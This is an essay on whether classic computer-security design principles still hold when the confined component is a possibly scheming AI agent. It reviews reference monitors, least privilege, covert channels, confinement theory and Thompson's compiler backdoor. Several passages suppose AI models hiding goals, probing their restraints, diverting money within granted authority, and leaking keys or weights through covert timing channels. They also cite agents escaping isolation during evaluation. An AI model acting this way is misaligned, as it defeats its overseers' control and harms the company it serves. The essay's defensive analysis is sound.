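# Do secure design principles hold when the component they confine is the adversary?

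## The 1975 principles and what they take for granted

Computer security design principles are general rules for designing the parts of a computer system that decide who may read, change or use what. The best-known list is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that sets out eight principles and adds two more with reservations.

Engineers now apply the 1975 list to AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a shell, a browser or a file system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) still treats the list as the canonical reference and presents its own design as the same principles in a new setting. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) includes two of its principles, least privilege and complete mediation, among its foundations.

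It is less clear whether the 1975 principles still hold when the confined program is an AI agent. The programs that designers wanted to confine in the 1970s did what their authors had written them to do. An agent runs on a model that may be able to look for weaknesses in its own restraints, and developers cannot yet rule out that the model is scheming, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend and hides this from them.

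### The eight rules, and two doubtful ones

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that in penetration exercises against many different general-purpose systems, users had always been able to write programs that gained unauthorized access to information. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles were a substitute for that knowledge, and experience suggested that following them made flaws fewer and less serious. The examples below come from the 1975 paper and from Smith (2012), a security consultant and textbook author who reviewed the principles.

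- Economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Ordinary use never reveals an unwanted way in, because ordinary users do not try it, so someone has to find it by reading the code line by line. In the paper's example, the core of the operating system protects itself with the same hardware that keeps users apart, which saves a second mechanism.
- Fail-safe defaults: base decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that the answer is no unless a rule says yes. A shop keeps its back door locked from the outside at all times. Users soon complain about a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed for years.
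- Complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Suppose a program opens a file and the owner then withdraws permission. A system that relies on its earlier answer will go on letting the program read.
- Open design: security should rest on keys or passwords, which are easy to protect and replace, and never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. The US National Security Agency protects classified information with an encryption standard whose tests and analyses are public.
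- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one, and give them to different holders. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes, and armies with nuclear launch codes.
- Least privilege: every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". On Unix systems the sudo command gives a user administrator's rights for one task and not for the whole day.
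- Least common mechanism: minimise whatever several users share and all depend on, since anything shared can carry information or interference between them. Two badly shielded audio cables in one bundle will leak sound into each other.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit. Passwords are Smith's example of failure, after decades in which experts have nagged people about them to little effect.

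The remaining two principles came from physical security, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought they applied only imperfectly to computers. Work factor means comparing the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. This is easy to calculate for a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Trying them all would take weeks of typing at a terminal, but less than half a second on a machine that tries a million a second. But many mechanisms cannot be defeated by trial and error. The attacker must wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming mistake, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that search would take.

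Compromise recording aims only to produce a trustworthy record that a breach has happened. With an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, for example, a thief can get the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, which the next user will notice. Software seldom shows such damage, and a clever intruder can undo both the harm and the record of it. The paper reported that designers rarely used the approach for this reason.

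Saltzer and Schroeder justify least privilege primarily as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error". An accident involves whichever permissions happen to be in use, so a program with fewer of them tends to do less harm. The rule may still help a great deal against an adversary, who picks the most harmful use of whatever permissions remain, but the original argument does not show how much.

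Smith found that five of the eight rules were still widely used in 2012: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Least common mechanism survived mostly because hardware became cheap. Mutually suspicious users had once shared a computer because separate ones cost too much, and they moved to separate machines as prices fell, without anyone invoking a principle. Economy of mechanism fared worse because companies depend on selling improvements, and each improvement adds complexity. Many people admired psychological acceptability, but few applied it. The two doubtful rules had become routine in the form of longer encryption keys and event logs.

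Efforts to replace the list mostly failed. In a longer version of the review, *Security Design Principles* (2012), Smith describes an international project for "generally accepted" principles that apparently ran out of money after 1999, and a 2003 revival that also failed. The US standards institute, NIST, began work in 2001 on a list that grew to thirty-three principles. One of them told designers to isolate systems open to the public from systems critical to the mission, which a company that depends on internet sales cannot do.

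Smith also listed complete mediation among the principles that had not survived, and of his verdicts this one has held up worst. Saltzer and Schroeder had called it the primary underpinning of a protection system. By 2012, Smith argued, networks had "nibbled" it to death, because a firewall, a spam filter and a virus scanner each see part of the traffic and none has enough information to make the whole decision. That is a good argument against relying on a single checkpoint, but not against requiring that some checkpoint catch every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts any number of enforcement points, provided that together they examine every security-relevant action before it runs and cannot be bypassed. Someone then has to check the gaps between them.

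### A payroll agent and the parts around it

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's payroll program. It may read the program's code, run the tests, fetch software packages and propose changes, but another person or system decides whether a change goes live. These permissions are modest, and a security team might be satisfied with them.

Those permissions are part of the company's security policy, the stated rules about which actions and flows of information it allows. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, calls a system secure if it meets the needs that the policy describes, and concludes that a system can be secure only relative to a policy. If the payroll company's policy does not mention employees' bank details, a system can leak them and still enforce the policy.

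The reference monitor checks each request against the policy and permits or refuses it. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured each protected object behind a wall with a guarded door, and the reference monitor is the guard. It must resist tampering and intercept every request, and it should be small enough for people to analyse completely. For the payroll agent, several programs share this role: the sandbox where the tests run, the proxy that delivers packages, and the permission check on the code server.

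The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. It includes the operating system under the sandbox, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds the policy itself. The word "trusted" is misleading because it means only that the system depends on a part, whether or not that part is trustworthy. An unreliable old proxy belongs to the trusted base if its failure would let the agent escape.

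A component is untrusted if the security argument assumes nothing about its behaviour. The researchers treat the AI model this way, much as an operating system treats any program a user starts. They do not claim that the model is hostile, and they neither assume nor rule out hidden aims. Good behaviour by the model is welcome as long as security does not depend on it alone.

This arrangement is appealing because it avoids an impossible task. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative kind of requirement, and proving that a system meets it would mean showing that somebody had anticipated every possible threat. Restricting what can happen doesn't require a list of threats. If the payroll agent has no route to the salary database, it cannot copy the salaries, whether the cause would have been a malicious web page, a blunder by the model or an aim that the model acquired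 in training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the objective in those terms, as preventing prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". This is a large attraction for a field that has trouble telling a confused model from a deceptive one.

An earlier paper, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), states the strongest version of the promise, which is that this architecture, guided by five principles, keeps the overall system secure even when it contains untrusted components. This is true under certain conditions, at least four of which should be treated separately because a designer can fully satisfy one without making progress on the others.

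### Four assumptions

The enforcing parts must be correct, and nothing may get past them. Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest machine makes the dependence plain. Several programs share one memory. A special register holds two numbers for the program now running: a base, which is the lowest address it may use, and a bound, which is the length of its stretch of memory. Hardware compares every address A that the program asks for with these numbers and lets the request through only if

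base ≤ A < base + bound.

Only a program running with the privileged state bit on can load new numbers into the register, and only the supervisor, the core of the operating system, runs with that bit on. An ordinary program therefore cannot reach another program's data, even if its author uses a trick that nobody foresaw. But the supervisor keeps the table of bases and bounds. If it makes a mistake, it may give a program the wrong stretch of memory, or the privileged bit itself, and the hardware will enforce the incorrect settings.

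A sandbox, a proxy, a code server and the operating systems beneath them serve as the payroll agent's supervisor, and together they contain far more code than anyone can read line by line. Every permission also gives the agent an interface it could attack. To fetch a package, for example, it must send requests to the proxy, so it could exploit a flaw in how the proxy reads them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted base, and compares the interfaces it can reach to an operating system kernel that must cope with any call a hostile program makes. The paper cites an incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure. Testing gives limited assurance against such attacks because it only shows that the trusted base refused the requests somebody thought of, and Saltzer and Schroeder judged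 that sample cases provide almost no information about the rest.

Least privilege also assumes that someone knows beforehand which permissions a job needs. Often someone does. In the 1975 paper's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for particular flights. These jobs are stable, and a manager can write them down. A phone app also does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose the permissions and the user can approve them at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the assumption fails for AI agents, because the user describes a task in ordinary language and the task changes as the work goes on.

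An agent asked to fix a rounding error in overtime pay may need only one file. If it is asked to prepare the program for next year's tax rules, it may need a package nobody anticipated, documentation from a government website and perhaps access to another team's code. A company that grants all this at the outset violates least privilege, because for most of the working day the agent will have more access than it needs. If the company grants little, the agent will keep stopping to ask for permission, and the person reviewing its requests will eventually approve them without reading them. Changing permissions during the work is a compromise, but then whatever predicts the agent's needs becomes part of the trusted base. Saltzer and Schroeder already regarded changing authorisations as a severe complication in 1975. They pointed out that to learn whether a user can reach a file, one must also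 ask whether that user can change the file's access rule, and then who can change the permissions on that rule.

Even if the company has a flawless guard and grants exactly the right permissions, the principles still assume that harmful acts need permissions that harmless work does not. This is true of access to the salary database. Correcting a rounding error doesn't require it, so withholding it prevents a theft without hindering the work. The assumption fails for permission to propose changes. An honest correction to the overtime calculation and a dishonest one that diverts a few cents of each payment are both edits to the same file, submitted the same way under the same authority, so the reference monitor allows both. This is harm within granted authority, meaning damage that a component does using only permissions it was rightly given. Tightening permissions can't remove it without also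 stopping the agent from doing its job.

The problem predates AI. Lampson observed that a commercial system has to keep outsiders from stealing and also keep insiders from misapplying money that they handle legitimately. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem with administrators, whose authority in a simple hierarchy has no check on its abuse. They noted that institutions outside computing rarely grant authority without such a check. A savings bank manager, for example, may release money to a customer who has lost the passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. To bring similar independent judgement into computing, they sketched a "prescript", which attaches a condition to the use of authority. The system might log the change, delay it for a day, or wait until a second person requests it. But judging how someone uses permissions is different from limiting them, and only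 limiting them comes with anything like the guarantee of the base and bound.

Security then depends on the judge and on the assumption that parties who check each other fail independently. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that when two keys are held by different people, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the protected information. Lampson explains that this is because subversion now "requires collusion". Lampson's standard example is a purchasing department, where ordering, receiving and payment each need a signature and no one may sign for more than one.

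A little arithmetic shows how much weight the word "independently" carries. Let two reviewers examine each change that the payroll agent proposes. The chance that a bad change passes both is

P(both miss it) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did).

If two reviewers each miss one bad change in ten and their mistakes are independent, one bad change in a hundred gets past both. But if the second reviewer is another copy of the model that did the first review, whatever fooled the first copy will probably fool the second, and the share that gets past both rises towards one in ten. The figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning is general. In a correlated failure, several safeguards fail together because they share a cause, so requiring two signatures on every change can give a company hardly more protection than requiring one.

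### Worker, asset and suspect

Saltzer and Schroeder treat the asset, the attacker and the protection mechanism as separate, with the mechanism standing between the other two. They allow that an intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user of the machine, but in their account that user is never also the asset being protected.

An AI model can be the asset to protect, a possible adversary and the worker, all at once. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are expensive to make and easy to copy, and anyone with a copy has the model. The developer therefore needs a boundary that keeps thieves out. If the model itself may be an adversary, the same boundary must stop it from sending anything out, including its own weights. But the model's work involves reading files, running programs and using networks, so the boundary needs many openings. These requirements conflict most inside the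 company that built the model, where an agent may be maintaining the software that stores and guards its weights.

This also makes the 1975 idea of accountability harder to apply. Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" to mean the entity accountable for what a running program does, and in their basic case it corresponded to a person outside the machine. A payroll agent that works under an engineer's account formally fits this scheme, but overnight it may make several hundred choices that the engineer never sees, and all of them will be logged as the engineer's.

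## Hostile programs in the first security theory, 1972–1985

Manufacturers in the early 1970s built their systems to defend against outsiders and assumed that the programs inside would behave as intended. The researchers who criticised those systems assumed instead that a user with a valid account might be an enemy, and that an honest user might be running an enemy's program. They did trust some people, namely the users they had vetted and the staff who built the protection mechanisms. Classic computer security is often described as if the researchers had shared the manufacturers' assumption. If they had, the 1975 principles would have little to offer against an agent that worked against its own operator.

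### An enemy with a valid account

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. Until then it had mostly cleared everyone who used a machine for the most secret information on it, which by definition removed the threat from inside. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system was safe without this precaution. Their designers had "never considered other than a benign environment", so they had built the controls to contain accidents.

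The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone who already has legitimate access and can write programs. This threat kept the Air Force from sharing its machines, yet Anderson noted that people often dismissed the idea as paranoid. He saw no need to distinguish foreign agents from disgruntled employees, and hoped that the neutral term would prevent "futile" arguments about motives. Engineers who treat an AI model as untrusted, without deciding whether it is hostile, take a similar approach.

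Anderson's defence was the reference monitor, which had to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse. He applied these requirements to a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The machine's bounds register confined each user's program, but a program that needed input or output had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with bounds checking suspended. The system therefore did not always invoke the bounds check. If the supervisor itself counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not tamper-proof.

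One of the break-ins shows the risk of removing only the tools that look dangerous. The operators of a GCOS III machine had barred ordinary users from assembly language and removed file handling and subroutines from the FORTRAN they could still use. The attackers used a remaining FORTRAN statement to run instructions disguised as data. They then used a file-system routine that left other users' passwords in memory they could read.

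Anderson's report also describes the Trojan horse, which he credited to Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency. The attacker offers the operators "a program so useful that they will use it", although someone outside their control wrote it. A text editor is ideal because it needs to open its users' files anyway. Of all the threats in the report, this is the closest to an AI agent, which a company also runs because it is useful. But a Trojan horse can only do what its author planned before delivery, while a malicious user can probe the system, send it nonsense and learn from the response. A scheming model would already be inside the system, like a Trojan horse, and could also experiment as a malicious user does.

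### Suspicion in both directions

Michael Schroeder, later a co-author of the 1975 list, wrote his doctoral thesis about programs that must work together without trusting each other (*Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, 1972). He imagined a consulting firm that has built an expensive model of traffic in a large city, and a planning board that wants to use it to compare expressway routes. The firm does not want the board to copy its survey data or algorithms, and the board does not want the firm to reveal the routes and costs under study.

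Schroeder's solution gives each program its own domain, which is a set of capabilities. A capability names an object and the operations that its holder may perform on it. The board's program can call a few entry points in the firm's domain but cannot read or change anything there. When it makes a call, the hardware adds capabilities for the data it passes to the firm's domain, and removes them when the firm's program returns. Multics, the time-sharing system on which Schroeder based the design, already had several domains for each user, but they were nested. A program could only call a domain that held at least all the caller's rights, so the caller had to trust whatever it called.

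The firm's traffic model is valuable, useful and under suspicion, much like an AI model. But the firm and the board each protect their own property from the other, while a company that runs its own AI model has both interests.

Schroeder set aside two problems. The firm's program might store the board's routes and reveal them later, which he thought very difficult to prevent by purely technical means. He suggested inspecting programs beforehand and relying on the law. The program might also give wrong answers. Once the firm's program is in its own domain, it can influence the board's program only through the values it returns. This limits the damage inside the computer, but the board will use those values to choose a road.

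### The borrowed program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, addressed the leak that Schroeder had set aside. A customer gives data to a service, a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson distinguished this risk from the danger that the service does its job badly. Bad work leaves incorrect output as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. He saw no general technical solution for bad work short of certifying the program, but he had some hope of preventing leaks.

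He wanted to confine any program, however clever or hostile. To show how hard this is, he listed ways a service could leak data to its owner. The service could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also use file locks. If the system stops one program from writing to a file while another has it open, the service can open and close a file in a pattern that the owner detects by trying to write to it. Finally, the service could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while its owner runs another program to measure the changes in the machine's speed.

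Lampson sorted these into storage channels, such as files and locks; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. For the payroll agent, a request for a software package is a legitimate channel that can carry much more information than a bill.

A simple rule would seal every route by barring a confined program from keeping memory between calls or calling any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it quite impractical, because even reading from a disk involves the supervisor. He therefore let a confined program call others, provided that each was either confined too or trusted not to leak. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. For example, the customer can work out the bill from a published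 price list, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. Masking the service's load on the machine uses more resources, because the supervisor has to make that load follow a pattern set by the customer, perhaps by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk reads.

The weak step is listing the channels. Lampson thought that a supervisor had a finite number of channels and that a designer could block them one by one, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples were the full range that he had "been able to think of". Such a list may be enough against a program written by someone with roughly the same ideas as the designer, but it is weaker protection against a program that can search for channels itself and may find one the designer missed.

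The principle of least common mechanism helps here because removing a shared mechanism also removes the channels that run through it, including those nobody has thought of. Of the eight principles, it probably depends least on the defender outsmarting the program.

### Why an honest user may not write down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave military secrecy a mathematical form. Their model attaches a label to every file and every running program. The labels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Writing λ(s) for the label of a running program s and λ(o) for the label of a file o, Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states the two rules as follows:

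- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o);
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The rules apply on top of any permissions a file's owner has set. An Unclassified program obviously should not read a Secret file. The second rule, which bans "writing down", seems odd at first because it stops a program labeled Secret from writing an Unclassified file even when its user is allowed to write that file.

Sandhu explains it with three users. Tom has a file called PRIVATE and lets Dick read it, but not Harry. Dick is loyal to Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry gave him. The editor works as expected and also copies PRIVATE into a new file that it gives Harry permission to read. Ordinary permissions do not stop this because the editor runs with Dick's permissions, which let him read PRIVATE, create files and decide who can read the files he creates.

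Now let Tom and Dick have Secret clearance and Harry none, and label PRIVATE Secret. For the theft to work, the editor must read PRIVATE and write the copy, and a program of Harry's must then read the copy. Under the two rules that would require

Secret = λ(PRIVATE) ≤ λ(editor) ≤ λ(copy) ≤ λ(Harry's program) = Unclassified,

which is impossible. If Dick starts the editor at the Secret level, it can read PRIVATE, but Harry cannot read anything it writes. If he starts it at the Unclassified level, Harry can read what it writes, but it cannot open PRIVATE. Nobody has to inspect the editor or suspect Harry. The argument does need the labels to stay fixed, and it gives Tom no protection if Harry has Secret clearance too.

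The ban does not apply to Dick himself. Sandhu writes that the model assumes human users will not leak, so Dick may log in at the Unclassified level and type an Unclassified letter. If he were dishonest, he could memorise the secret and type that instead. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise says that a malicious user with a high clearance does not need covert channels. The central model of the period therefore treated programs as suspect and assumed that people were trustworthy, which is nearly the reverse of the common account of it.

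An AI agent is a program under these rules, but companies want to give it some of a person's discretion. The payroll agent reads confidential code and sends requests to a public package server, so each request is a write down. If the company applied the rule strictly, the agent could fetch nothing. Designers faced this problem long before AI. When Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, fitted the labels to ordinary commercial data processing, he let the system-control programs write down despite the rule. Such exceptions may be unavoidable, but the company has to trust any program that has one.

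The rules also protect only secrecy. An Unclassified program is allowed to write to a Secret file, so it can corrupt that file. Kenneth Biba therefore proposed integrity labels with both inequalities reversed, so that unreliable information cannot flow into reliable files. Under Biba's version, a program allowed to change the payroll code could not read an unvetted web page. That restriction would block many attacks on agents, but it would also block much of the work that companies want agents to do.

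### Leaks through time and load

Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, saw that Lampson's borrowed program and the military's Trojan horse posed the same problem. If an operating system provably enforces the ban on writing down, and its designers have labelled everything that can store information, the storage channels are closed. Finding everything that can store information takes care. Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* give the example of a Secret user who creates a file called "agents". When an Unclassified user tries to create a file with the same name and fails, the failure reveals that the other file exists. The problem is worse in databases. If a ship carries classified cargo, an Unclassified clerk may see the ship listed as empty and try to load it. One remedy is to have the database give the clerk a cover story.

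Lipner found covert channels much harder to close. A program can signal by using more or less of the machine, and another can receive the signal by timing its own work. Lipner suggested giving every program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity, but a person at the terminal could still time the program with a watch. He concluded that closing these channels would degrade performance unreasonably, and might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

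Not all engineers took timing channels seriously. On the history site Multicians, Tom Van Vleck recalls telling a colleague at Honeywell, around 1976, that they were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague, Bob Mullen, showed him two programs running on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Text typed into the first came out of the second a few seconds later, at teletype speed, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The first program sent the text by either reading or not reading certain pages of a public file, and the second received it by measuring how long the same pages took to load. Neither program did anything the rules forbade. Van Vleck concluded that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel. Closing just the processor channel would require the scheduler to assign fixed time slots and leave the processor idle whenever a program did not use its slot.

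Van Vleck proposed inspecting programs for Trojan horses before letting them run at a given level. He expected this to be easier than inspecting the core of an operating system, which people had to do anyway. He may have been right about ordinary applications, but an AI model is harder to inspect than an operating system's core, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights and establish that it has no hidden aim.

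### How much can leak, and how fast

Designers who cannot close a covert channel can limit its speed, as Lampson had suggested. The US National Computer Security Center first published its criteria for evaluating secure systems, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* rates any speed above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most applications. If a channel might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should if possible be able to record its use, so that administrators can notice a serious leak.

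These limits are compromises with performance, and how much they protect depends on the size of the secret. At 1 bit per second, a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes roughly 250,000 years to leak, while a kilobyte (8,000 bits) takes a little over two hours. The table adds a 256-bit encryption key and some other speeds. Its last column reflects Sandhu's report that channels can reach several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit them.

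| Secret | 0.1 bit/s | 1 bit/s | 100 bits/s | 1 million bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
| 1 kilobyte | 22 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 1 terabyte | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 93 days |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Confinement can therefore protect the weights of a large model very well, even if it leaves open covert channels whose bandwidth a 1980s evaluator would have called high. It does little to stop the leak of a password, a key or a short message to an accomplice. This puts the weights at risk too, because short secrets often protect large files. If a 256-bit key is all that protects the server where the weights are stored, four minutes of leaking at 1 bit per second could let someone outside copy the whole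 terabyte over a normal network connection. These figures are for a single covert channel and exclude legitimate channels, which may carry megabytes a day for a working agent.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to judging a channel by speed alone. Engineers usually rate a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry a long message. Moskowitz and Kang imagined a channel that takes 1 clock tick to send the first bit, 2 for the next, then 4, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. They proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, under which the designer states how many bits, leaked in how much time and with what accuracy, would do harm.

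They also calculated how much using noise to slow a channel delays honest work. In their example, an Unclassified user can update a database only if every user at a higher level votes to accept the change, and a trusted program hides the individual votes. A hostile program among the voters can signal 1 by rejecting the change. To signal 0 it accepts, but the signal gets through only if everyone else accepts too. Random rejections by the others therefore add noise to the channel, but they also delay honest updates. If each of 13 other voters rejects with probability p, a 0 gets through with probability (1 − p)¹³. With no hostile program present, all 15 parties may reject at random, and an honest user needs 1 / (1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average. At p = 0.1, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an update takes about 5 attempts. At p = 0.3, the capacity is about 0.005, and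 an update takes about 211 attempts. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 thus cuts the capacity by a factor of about 29 and lengthens the honest user's wait by a factor of about 43.

They thought some defences could reduce performance less than this. Their "pump" passes messages from a low security level to a high one. It stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on the high side's recent average response time, so a program on the high side has little control over the timing. Performance hardly suffers as long as the two sides work at about the same speed. They still believed that practical high-assurance systems would always have some covert channels.

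### What no algorithm can decide

Some researchers have drawn a broader conclusion from the theory of computation. It starts from the access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) added commands that change the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates new rows and columns. For instance, a file's owner might use one to let a colleague read the file. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacks it. Saltzer and Schroeder had raised an informal version of this question when they asked who can change the permissions on an access rule.

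Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row and column of the table. The symbol on the square becomes a right, another right links the square to its neighbour, and each step of the machine becomes a command. One chosen right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always tell whether this right will appear could also tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible.

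Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, apply the same kind of reasoning to AI. Suppose a procedure could always tell correctly whether running any given program on its input would harm people. Take a harmless program T and write a new one that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly if T finishes, so the procedure would again solve Turing's problem and therefore cannot exist. A superintelligent machine could in principle run any program, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safely contained.

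The proofs are sound, but the conclusion about containment is too strong. The proofs show that no predictor can be right about every possible program, and a guard can work without predicting what a program will do. The base and bound register checks only the address requested, so it confines even programs whose behaviour no algorithm could foresee. A checker can also refuse every program that it fails to verify. No theorem rules this out, although it makes the system less useful because the checker will refuse some harmless programs too.

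Designers can also choose a system for which an algorithm can answer the question. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that one exists if each command makes only one elementary change. One also exists if commands cannot create new rows or columns, since the number of possible tables is then finite. With two programs, three files and two kinds of right, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 tables, which a computer can check in an instant, though the number grows very quickly as the system gets larger. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, studied a more restricted set of rules for passing on rights and found a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the system. For the payroll agent, the simplest choice is to fix its permissions for the length of a job, so that someone can learn what it can reach just by reading the table.

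A guard can check an address or a right, but it has no test for "harm to people", so it cannot stop harm done within granted authority, such as the dishonest overtime edit. Alfonseca and colleagues' argument does point towards this real difficulty, though the difficulty is not one of computability.

A proof about a restricted system also covers only the design. Anderson wanted vetted staff to write the security software in a secure environment, using certified or independently checked compilers in case a compiler planted a trap door.

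## When the guard is built by something untrusted, 1974 to now

Anderson had good reason to worry about trap doors, which are hidden ways past a system's controls that somebody builds in on purpose. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) described attacks they made on Multics as US Air Force officers between March 1972 and June 1973. Multics was then the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force had proposed improving its security, but Honeywell, the manufacturer, thought it was already secure enough, so the Air Force set out to collect evidence that it was not.

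### A trap door in the Pentagon

Besides looking for existing flaws, the two officers planted trap doors to test whether quality checks would catch them and whether Honeywell would ship them to customers. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall putting one into the development machine at MIT. Honeywell then delivered the trap door to the Multics computer in the Pentagon's basement. The 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. It was harmless as installed, but changing a single instruction would have made it malicious.

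None of the principles on the 1975 list would have stopped this delivery. A reference monitor has to resist tampering by the programs it checks, but this change arrived as part of the operating system, along with Honeywell's legitimate code. Multics recorded when each file had last changed, but those records were little help because Karger and Schell erased the traces after rehearsing the attack on a second Multics machine.

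They had altered the system's executables, the machine instructions that a computer runs, but not its source code, the text that programmers write. A customer could therefore remove such a trap door by translating the source code again, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for this purpose. But Karger and Schell saw that the compiler, the program that does the translating, could itself add a trap door to the operating system. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was written in PL/I and translated its own new versions, so it could also give each of them the ability to add the trap door.

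### Why reading the source is not enough

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about this possibility and built such a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) introduces it with a harmless example. Programs in the language C use the symbol \n for a new line, and the compiler, also a C program, turns the symbol into a number. To add \v for a vertical tab, the compiler's programmers must first write the tab's number, 11, into the source code, because the existing compiler rejects the new symbol. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the new executable already handles it. The source no longer contains the number 11, but every later version of the compiler still translates \v correctly, because the executable used to compile it inserts the number.

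A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson's compiler made the Unix login program accept a secret password as well as the real one. Whenever it compiled a compiler, it inserted both the code for this backdoor and the code that copies it into new compilers. Thompson could then remove the malicious code from the compiler's source without losing the backdoor.

Recompiling does not reveal the problem. If s is the innocent source code and c the executable, then

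compile(s, c) = c,

where the first item in the brackets is the code to translate and the second is the compiler that translates it. This holds for an honest compiler and also for a corrupted one that reproduces itself. Reading s tells an inspector what c would do if an honest compiler had made it. Whether the earlier compiler was honest depends on the one before it, and the inspector never gets to the start of the chain by reading source code.

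Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have planted a trap door in another program that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. He also suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it contains no Trojan horse. This advice doesn't help with code from an AI model, because nobody can yet establish that the model is trustworthy.

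### Compiling twice

Many specialists came to regard Thompson's attack as undetectable. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that it can be detected, using an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in a few sentences in 1998. In the simplest case a company has a compiler's executable c, which supposedly came from compiling its own source code s. The company also needs a second compiler, t, from somewhere else. It then takes three steps:

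1. Compile s with t, and call the result d.
2. Compile s again, this time with d, and call the result e.
3. Compare e with c, bit by bit.

Different compilers translate the same program into different instructions, so d is unlikely to match c. But if neither t nor c contains hidden code, d and c both do what s describes. Wheeler compares this to two C compilers that each translate a program for printing 2 + 2. The two executables differ, but both print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is another executable. Given s as input, d and c must therefore produce the same output, so e equals c. If c contains hidden code and t does not, then neither d nor e contains any, since s has none to pass on, and the comparison fails because e differs from c.

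Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that if e and c are identical, and certain assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to the source. A second proof shows that an honest compiler will pass under normal conditions, one of which is that it always gives the same output for the same input.

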